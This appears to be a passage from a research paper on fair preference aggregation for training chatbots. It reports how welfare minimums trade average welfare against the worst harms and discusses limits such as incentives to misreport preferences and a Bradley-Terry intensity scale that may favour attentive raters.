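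For the chatbot responses from 2,387 people, the model with the highest total welfare, standard training and the random method all left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a minimum level of welfare removed the worst harms but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for most of this loss. That gives people a reason to exaggerate how badly a model would treat them, and the proofs about honest reporting do not cover the minimums.

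The method also needs a scale for comparing how strongly different people care. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, so someone who chooses more consistently appears to care more, although she may just have read the responses more carefully. This scale does not favour the rich directly, but it can favour people with more time or attention. The minimums also protect only people whose choices the developer has collected. They do not protect a job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects unless the developer collected choices from applicants as well as employers.
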